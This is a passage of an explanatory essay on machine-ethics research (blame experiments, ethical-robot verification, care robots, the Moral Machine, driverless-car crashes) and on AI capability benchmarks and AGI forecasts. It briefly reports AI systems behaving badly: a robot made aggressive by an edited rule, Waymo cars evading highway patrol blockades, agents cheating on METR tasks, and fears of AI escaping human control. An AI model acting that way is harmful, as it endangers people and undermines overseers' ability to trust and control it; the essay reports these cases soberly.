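Philosophers had asked what a machine ought to do, and programmers had asked how to make it do that. Psychologists then asked what ordinary people expect from a machine, and whether they expect the same from a person.

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants read about a runaway train carrying four miners who would die unless someone switched it to another track, where it would kill one person. Some participants read that a human repairman had to decide, and others that a repair robot did. Participants more strongly expected the robot to sacrifice one person for four, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing.

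In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found the difference again in three later studies. Participants blamed a human more for acting than for doing nothing, but did the opposite for a mechanical-looking robot. When a picture showed a humanoid robot, participants judged it more as they would a person. A manufacturer could therefore change how people judge a robot's decision by giving it a face.

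The pattern does not fully hold in every dilemma. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz used a military case and found that participants applied the same norms to people and artificial agents but blamed them to different degrees. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports, citing a set of more than 80 randomised experiments, that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

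These results are awkward for anyone who wants to build a robot by copying a good person. Suppose a decent repairman refuses to kill one miner to save four, and many people understand. If a robot refuses, they may say that it let four people die. This judgment could be wrong, and the participants were reacting to short stories about robots they would never meet. But a company or navy that used such a robot would have to deal with the blame, whether or not it was deserved.

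### Can anyone prove that the robot will behave?

The engineers' own contribution is clearest in Alan Winfield's work. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) recalled that he had thought an ethical robot impossible until 2014. He changed his mind after thinking about why someone stops a stranger from walking into a hole. The helper must be good but must also be able to predict the fall, and roboticists already had simulators for making predictions.

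Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave each predicted outcome a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, with 4 for a slow collision. In their example, a human is walking towards a hole and the robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
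| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A robot programmed to protect only itself would go left or stand still. But the human's danger scores differ between actions, so Winfield's rule selects the action with the lowest one, and the robot goes right and bumps into her. Every half second, the real robot evaluated about 30 actions, predicting ten seconds ahead for each. The simulation ran 600 times faster than real time, just fast enough to cover those 300 seconds in half a second. The small robot's own computer couldn't handle this, so a laptop ran the simulation over WiFi.

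The robot protected a single stand-in every time, but an engineer will want to know whether it always would. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) tried to find out with model checking, which examines every way a program could run instead of a sample of trials. They modelled the scene as a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, a robot and two humans. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

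They could not prove that no human would ever fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. But they did prove that a human never fell in when the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. This is a stronger guarantee than any number of successful trials, but it applies only to the grid. On a laboratory floor, a robot may be wrong about where the human is.

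A proof also can't stop a robot's owner from changing its rules. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield built a robot that watched a person approach a set of buttons and, if she was heading for a wrong one, waved its arms to point out the right one. The robot predicted what the person would do and whether she or the robot would get a reward. When they changed the rule for using these predictions, the robot became competitive or even aggressive. Anyone who can edit the rule can make the same change, and the better the robot's predictions are, the more harm it can do.

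In *Machine Ethics: The Design and Governance of Ethical AI and Autonomous Systems*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019) counted only five groups of experiments that had demonstrated an ethical robot of any kind, all of them in laboratories. In 2025 Winfield wrote that there were still no ethical robots in real use. He described machine ethics as basic research by a very small community, and thought the ethics of the people who make and use robots was much more urgent.

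### Care and companion robots

Care robots brought in researchers who study relationships. The best-known early care robot is Paro, a furry robot seal that its makers began selling in Japan in the mid-2000s. It responds to touch and sound, and care homes use it to comfort people with dementia. Paro is far less intelligent than a real seal and makes no moral decisions of the kind found in trolley problems.

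In "Alone Together" (2011), Sherry Turkle, an MIT researcher who studies people's relationships with technology, described an elderly woman whose son had broken off contact with her. The woman stroked Paro and told it that she knew it was sad. The care home's staff were pleased, but Turkle was troubled that someone in such distress was confiding in a machine that understood nothing. Noel Sharkey and the psychologist Amanda Sharkey listed related worries in "Granny and the Robots" (2012), including less human contact, loss of privacy and deception.

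Turkle and the Sharkeys asked how a machine affects the relationships around it. Programs such as MedEthEx treat the people and the choices as fixed and search for the best action. But a robot could choose the best action every time and still make a family feel they needn't visit.

Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested whether Paro helped 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. One group had sessions with the robot, another had the same robot with its electronics switched off, and a third had their usual care. Participants talked to and looked at the working Paro more than the switched-off one, but the three groups did not clearly differ on a standard measure of agitation. Much of what Paro offered could therefore have come from a soft toy, without deceiving anyone.

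Some of the engineering in care robots came directly from weapons research. Arkin told Robohub that he thought his military framework could also govern personal care robots, and he later helped build one that watches a patient talking to a health adviser. Winfield, Michael and colleagues described how the robot detects when the patient shouts, goes quiet for too long or gets up to leave, and intervenes with speech and gestures. If the adviser suggests a medicine that has harmed the patient before, the robot points this out. It watches for breaches of a few fixed rules, like the governor on an armed robot.

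### The Moral Machine

Scheutz and Malle pointed out that a car can kill even though it carries no weapons. In the early 2010s, as Google's self-driving cars covered more miles, writers began to adapt the trolley problem to them. According to Electronic Design's *Researchers try to teach robots to be good*, the philosopher Patrick Lin asked whether a car that can't avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists should hit the one wearing a helmet. That rider is more likely to survive, but the choice would punish people for riding responsibly.

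Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used a website to collect about 40 million decisions from some 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories for *The Moral Machine experiment*, the largest study in this literature. The team included psychologists, an economist and an anthropologist. Their social science question was whether people around the world agree about what a machine should do, which a programmer would not learn by taking the right answer from a handful of ethicists.

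Each visitor saw 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car's brakes had failed, and had to choose whether it would stay on course or swerve. Each option would kill a different group of one to five characters. The program varied nine factors, such as the characters' age and sex, how many there were, and whether they were crossing legally. Because it varied many factors at once, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered.

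They expressed each preference as a difference in probability. For age, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. If one group lives and the other dies, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the young about three times in four. The other two strong preferences were for saving humans over pets and for saving more lives. Visitors had weaker preferences for sparing women, athletes and people of high status, and a very weak one for staying on course.

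The researchers then grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters:

- Western: North America and much of Europe.
- Eastern: among others, Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- Southern: Latin America, and France with some territories it once governed.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also favoured women and fit characters more strongly, and had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. In countries with greater economic inequality, people treated rich and poor characters less equally. Among the 492,921 visitors who answered questions about themselves, age, sex, education and politics made little difference to their choices.

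Awad and colleagues acknowledged that visitors to the website chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. They argued that their data were still credible because the clusters fit known cultural differences. That is reasonable support for the comparison between countries but weaker support for any exact figure, because people who use a website about driverless cars are probably younger and more interested in technology than other people in their countries.

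### What the Moral Machine could not measure

Visitors to the Moral Machine had no way to say that a car should ignore age or sex, so Bigman and Gray (2020) ran a simpler version with about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas the Moral Machine's results showed a strong preference for saving the young.

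Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had contributed to the preference for equality. The first two options mentioned killing someone, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. It could just as accurately have described a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had used more neutral wording in a second study, and large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and status. But Awad and colleagues noted that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

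The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each factor after finishing their dilemmas. The midpoint of each slider meant equal treatment. Most visitors moved the status slider there, even though they had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. They still clearly favoured the young on the age slider. The slider data are better evidence than the dilemmas alone, though each slider started near the visitor's earlier answers, which may have discouraged people from moving it far.

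Other experiments suggest that public preferences are even less settled. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, found that participants' answers depended heavily on whether they imagined themselves as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants tended to protect themselves, but became more willing to save the larger group as more lives were at stake. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a study that included an option missing from the Moral Machine, in which the car stays in its lane and brakes hard. Participants preferred this option even when it did not produce the best result.

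A more basic criticism is that these dilemmas hardly ever happen. A car would have to be going too fast to stop, have failed brakes, and be able to predict exactly who would die in each case. Awad and colleagues answered that nobody knows how often such cases occur, and that people should agree on a rule beforehand however rare they are. Their answer doesn't show that the rule deserves much attention. A better answer is that cars distribute small risks all day, for instance by passing closer to a cyclist to stay further from a lorry. Suppose two programs both reduce deaths from 100 to 30, but one kills 24 passengers and 6 cyclists while the other kills 3 passengers and 27 cyclists. Somebody has to choose between them even if no car ever faces a trolley problem.

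Critics also object that a majority preference is not a moral justification. If most people wanted cars to spare the rich, that would be a reason to worry about their values. Awad and colleagues largely accepted this, writing that public preferences should not necessarily decide policy, but that a government that overrules them should expect to explain why. But they weren't entirely consistent, since they also hoped that machines would "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community settles on.

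Germany had already rejected some of the public's preferences. In 2017 an ethics commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, recommended that cars put human life before animals and property, but ruled out any distinction by age, sex or other personal features. In 2021 the German parliament put much the same rule into its law on driverless vehicles. The rule matched the preference of the Moral Machine's visitors for sparing humans over animals, but its basis in the legal principle of equal treatment conflicted with their preference for sparing the young, one of their three strongest.

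### Driverless cars on real roads

Driverless cars raised hard questions for lawyers and engineers, though rarely about whom to sacrifice in a crash. One question was who counts as the driver. In 2016 the US road safety regulator told Google that it would treat the car's software as the driver under some safety standards. This settled which rules the equipment had to meet, but not who would be held responsible if the car killed someone.

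In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, as something unknown and as a bicycle, and was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's emergency braking while the software was in control and relied on the operator behind the wheel, who was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber.

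To avoid killing Herzberg, the car needed to recognise a person and slow down, and the company needed to assume that a bored supervisor would stop watching. A theory about whose life to spare would not have saved her. The Andersons had argued in 2011 that constant supervision removes the benefit of autonomy, and this crash suggests that people are also bad at supervising constantly.

Waymo gives more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week, and its own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026). But California barred the company's cars from freeways in November 2026, after several drove into a closed construction area and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

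## How have capabilities and forecasts moved since 2016?

While engineers and lawyers argued about cars and weapons, other AI systems were improving much faster, but AI researchers' forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. The forecast date then moved 17 years closer in under two and a half years. By November 2026, some forecasters thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027, although earlier that year the median expert on a large panel had still put AGI at 2050.

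### AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go has too many positions for the kind of search that Deep Blue used in chess, and many experts had thought such a win was about ten years away. AlphaGo could only play Go, which it learned partly from records of human games and partly by playing against itself.

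GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was much less specialised. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text, but given a few examples, it could also translate, answer questions and write simple code. This suggested that developers might get more general systems from much the same training on a larger scale. Few people outside the field paid attention until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a later model that anyone could talk to for free.

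### Tests that models have outgrown

The nonprofit ARC Prize designs its ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and on 96% of the levels it needed fewer moves than the median person, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

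That score depended on software that was adapted to OpenAI's models and preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. ARC Prize doesn't consider even a perfect score proof of AGI, because the games are a closed and limited world.

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

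FrontierMath's problems have known answers, and famous open problems seemed much further off. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In 2025 another group of experts disagreed widely about the same milestone. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave it an 81% chance by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%. AI seems to have solved one of the seven problems, on the equations that describe fluid flow, in September 2026. In November AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

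In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight that nobody can schedule, and they were right that hardly anyone would predict the date. But companies have improved their models largely by spending more on computing and training, which is a form of what Armstrong and Sotala called grind, so it seems that enough grind can produce insight.

However, mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for AI. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is fairly easy when a computer can check them, as in mathematics and programming, but much harder when people disagree about what a good answer is.

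### How METR measures a time horizon

The most influential evidence about AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the time horizons of AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two.
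2. It sets an AI agent the same tasks, six times each, and checks the results for cheating.
3. It fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success for each length of task.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

Suppose, to make up a simple case, that an AI's odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long:

| Time a person needs | AI's odds of success | Chance of success |
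|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

This AI has a 50% time horizon of eight hours and an 80% time horizon of two hours, so a reader who sees one of these figures in a headline needs to know which it is.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

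Horizons have grown exponentially, but the rate depends on the starting year. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January 2026 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 had been 165 and 109 days. METR thought the new tasks were probably drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty, which changed the apparent trend.

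The measurements are also least reliable for long tasks, where they matter most. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729. By May 2026 the best models were succeeding at so many of the long tasks that METR called any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

METR therefore added much longer tasks and published new results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A rough calculation gives a rate of the same order. GPT-4's 50% horizon was about three and a half minutes in March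 2023. If Astra's was 40 hours at its release in September 2026, the horizon had doubled 9.4 times in 42 months, or about once every four and a half months.

### From an hour and a half to eight hours

In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The longest 80% horizon was then 1.5 hours. Getting from 1.5 to 8 takes a 5.3-fold increase, or about 2.4 doublings, so the date follows from the doubling time:

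| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months | November 2026 |
| 4 months | 10 months | February 2027 |
| 7 months | 17 months | September 2027 |

The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If each meant the middle of the year, superforecasters expected the horizon to double about every 11 months, experts every 21 months and the public every four and a half years. The slowest long-run doubling time METR had measured was seven months, so all three groups expected growth to slow markedly. That wasn't absurd, since exponential growth has to end at some point, but nothing in METR's data suggested that it was about to end.

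The panel also forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

From there, eight hours is about 1.4 doublings away. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, apparently at 50% reliability. If the 80% horizon were a quarter of that, as in the made-up example, it would be ten hours. AI may therefore have passed the panel's milestone in 2026, though METR's change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

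### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people, unstated background knowledge and results that are hard to score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

For its November update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

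*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data of this kind discredit the famous forecasts. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* claims that real tasks inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's benchmark, and that the gap is widening. Naam is clearly right that the horizons on real tasks are shorter. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours has a 50% horizon of perhaps two and a half hours, while METR's benchmark suggests about 40 hours.

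OpenAI's figures give less support to Naam's case about growth. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. Naam relies on the 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly but is arguably the better measure for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

If AI's time horizon in real work is one-sixteenth as long as on the benchmark, it is four doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, AI would reach any given horizon in real work 16 months later than on the benchmark, and a forecaster who ignored the gap would be wrong by that much. The error would be much larger if the horizon also grew more slowly in real work, and seven months of data from one company are not enough to tell whether it does.

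In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. The six included the two models that led Epoch's general index of capabilities, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI can do AI research, progress may speed up by itself, as Good predicted in 1965. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 looking for signs of this. They concluded that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in earlier years, judging by scores on well-specified tests, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. They would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

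Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a plausible reason, which was to keep competitors from learning how to speed up their own research, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics also doubt METR's independence, because it can do such work only while Anthropic gives it access. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

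### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers almost the same questions four times. The table gives the years in which HLMI, and the automation of every occupation, become 50% likely:

| Survey | Researchers analysed | HLMI | Years away | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
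| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts calculates these dates from an average of researchers' forecasts, although people often call them medians. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. This method gives firm sceptics more influence than a median would. For example, if three researchers give HLMI by 2040 chances of 60%, 50% and 1%, the middle researcher's date is 2040, but the average chance by then is only 37%, so the published date would be later.

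The forecast date moved only two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, despite GPT-3. Grace (2022) pointed out in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the wait had shortened by about eight years, mostly because six years had passed. The date then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between them, but the surveys can't show that it caused the change, because the researchers had also seen GPT-4 in March 2023 and AI Impacts had widened the survey from two publication venues to six. Even so, anyone looking for an effect of shorter forecasts on research about machine morality should look mainly after 2022.

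For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less in those venues than they used to. The low response rate would distort the result if people who expect advanced AI soon were more likely to reply. In 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but reply rates could still vary with people's views within each group.

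The age of the answers is a more serious problem. AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the respondents had seen none of the test results from 2025 and 2026. The 2042 date comes from respondents whose median forecast was that AI would take 30 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, but AI apparently solved one in 2026.

The date for all occupations, 2098, is harder to make sense of because it is 56 years later than the date for every task. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second date should be little or no later than the first. AI Impacts thinks that different definitions and wording may explain part of the gap. Question order could also contribute. Before estimating when all occupations could be automated, respondents had considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one that would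 be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind.

So a change of wording can shift the answer by far more than eight years of AI progress did. This is a good reason to distrust the dates, but the trend is more informative because the questions stayed nearly the same. Both dates moved earlier after 2022, the one for all occupations by 66 years over two surveys. But that date is plainly unstable, since it had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022.

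### A panel, a model and several individuals

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more recent survey, in April and May 2026, and defined more carefully how its AGI question would be settled. It asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI existed. To count, a system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The widely quoted date of 2050 assumes that it happens. On the same assumption, the forecast gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

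Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100 makes the date later. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional forecast, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the panel's 50% and 75% points, or about 2057. The superforecasters' conditional date was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'.

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts very fast progress, became known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027. Its forecasters have since published regular updates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, which they defined as AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In August their median dates were November 2027 for Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2029 for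 Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

In one of their methods, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months. He assumed an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the method gives a date of May 2028. His overall date was earlier because he also used other methods.

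The starting figure is very uncertain. A METR experiment found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4. The date would be May 2029 with a starting figure of 1.2 and September 2027 with a starting figure of 4. As with Moravec's estimate of the brain, a large error in one input moves the date by only a year or two if growth is steady, so the assumption of steady growth deserves more scrutiny than the starting figure.

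In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts because of METR's report on Anthropic. If AI research was going twice as fast and AI accounted for 80% of that, AI alone sped up research by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8). In August, even under Kokotajlo's model, the chance of so large a speedup by November had been less than 4%. All the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They defined this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

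They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. A bigger weakness is that their calculation depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. At the low end of METR's range, where research was going only 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation gives AI's contribution as about 1.2, which would not have been surprising. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the update in *Quickly, There’s No Time* and put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought some people were overreacting to METR's report after failing to react to earlier evidence.

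Scott Alexander is more cautious in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. He also gives an even chance that such AI, once it exists, would take less than ten years to do half of those jobs in practice. Estimating when offices will change means adding the two periods together.

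By autumn 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was predicting AGI in 2028 or 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave 2028 as his central date in 2011 and still thought it about 50% likely in 2023. Most other forecasters have moved towards his estimate. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that GPT-6 Astra could already be called AGI. According to Ballerano (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?*, Brockman also called the concept of AGI grey, blurred and even "spiritual".

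Employees were warning about the same prospect. Portfolio wrote at the start of October that hardly a day had passed in recent weeks without someone in the industry speaking out about the dangers of AI, and that those who feared a loss of human control included current and former staff of the leading laboratories. In November Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes that timescale as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom think in years.

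### Definitions, opinions and interests

Some of these forecasts differ because they are about different things:

| Forecaster | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts survey | AI better and cheaper at every task, including physical ones | 2042 |
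| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI that most panellists recognise | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | AI better and cheaper in every occupation | 2098 |

Asking the same people different questions isolates the effect of a definition. The two AI Impacts dates come close to this comparison, and they are 56 years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute isolated differences of opinion by asking different groups the same question about the eight-hour software tasks, and their answers differed by nine years. The three AI Futures forecasters share a definition, a model and an office culture, but their August dates for an automated coder still differed by more than two years.

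The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The panel's median expert gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it arrived this century. Definitions can't explain this gap, because the project's AI would have to beat top human experts at virtually everything, which is at least as demanding as the panel's AGI. The panel answered six months earlier, before METR's report, and its question also requires a product on sale at a reasonable price. But most of the difference seems to come from disagreement about whether AI can soon speed up its own development.

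The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 shows a similar mixture of views. Playtech reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. About two thirds therefore expected it by 2031, far earlier than the panel's date, though the poll set a lower standard. Yet 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must have expected one very soon.

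Several of these forecasters also have something to gain from a particular date. Company leaders raise money on the promise of powerful AI, and Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft tie financial consequences to the arrival of AGI, so Brockman's remark had financial implications too. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to pause, and an early date makes a pause more urgent. Academic researchers with long careers ahead may prefer to think that their skills will stay valuable. Such interests are a reason to check a forecast, but they don't show that it is wrong, and some of the people with the strongest interests have recently been among the most accurate.

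### Who was too slow?

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, expecting much slower progress than occurred. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

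He also gave low marks to his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but a model scored 53% a year early. He did better on METR's 80% horizon, predicting six hours by the end of 2026 when most people expected three.

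Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* was too low, predicting that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, though, real progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario.

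Todd attributes most of his forecasting errors to two mistakes. He didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged progress on tests where scores were still low. Going from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so if that pace continues, a score of 10% will next rise to something closer to 20% than to 12%.

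AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

A different set of forecasts leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and by September it had settled five of them. Only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four, all of which overestimated the speed of progress, were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year.

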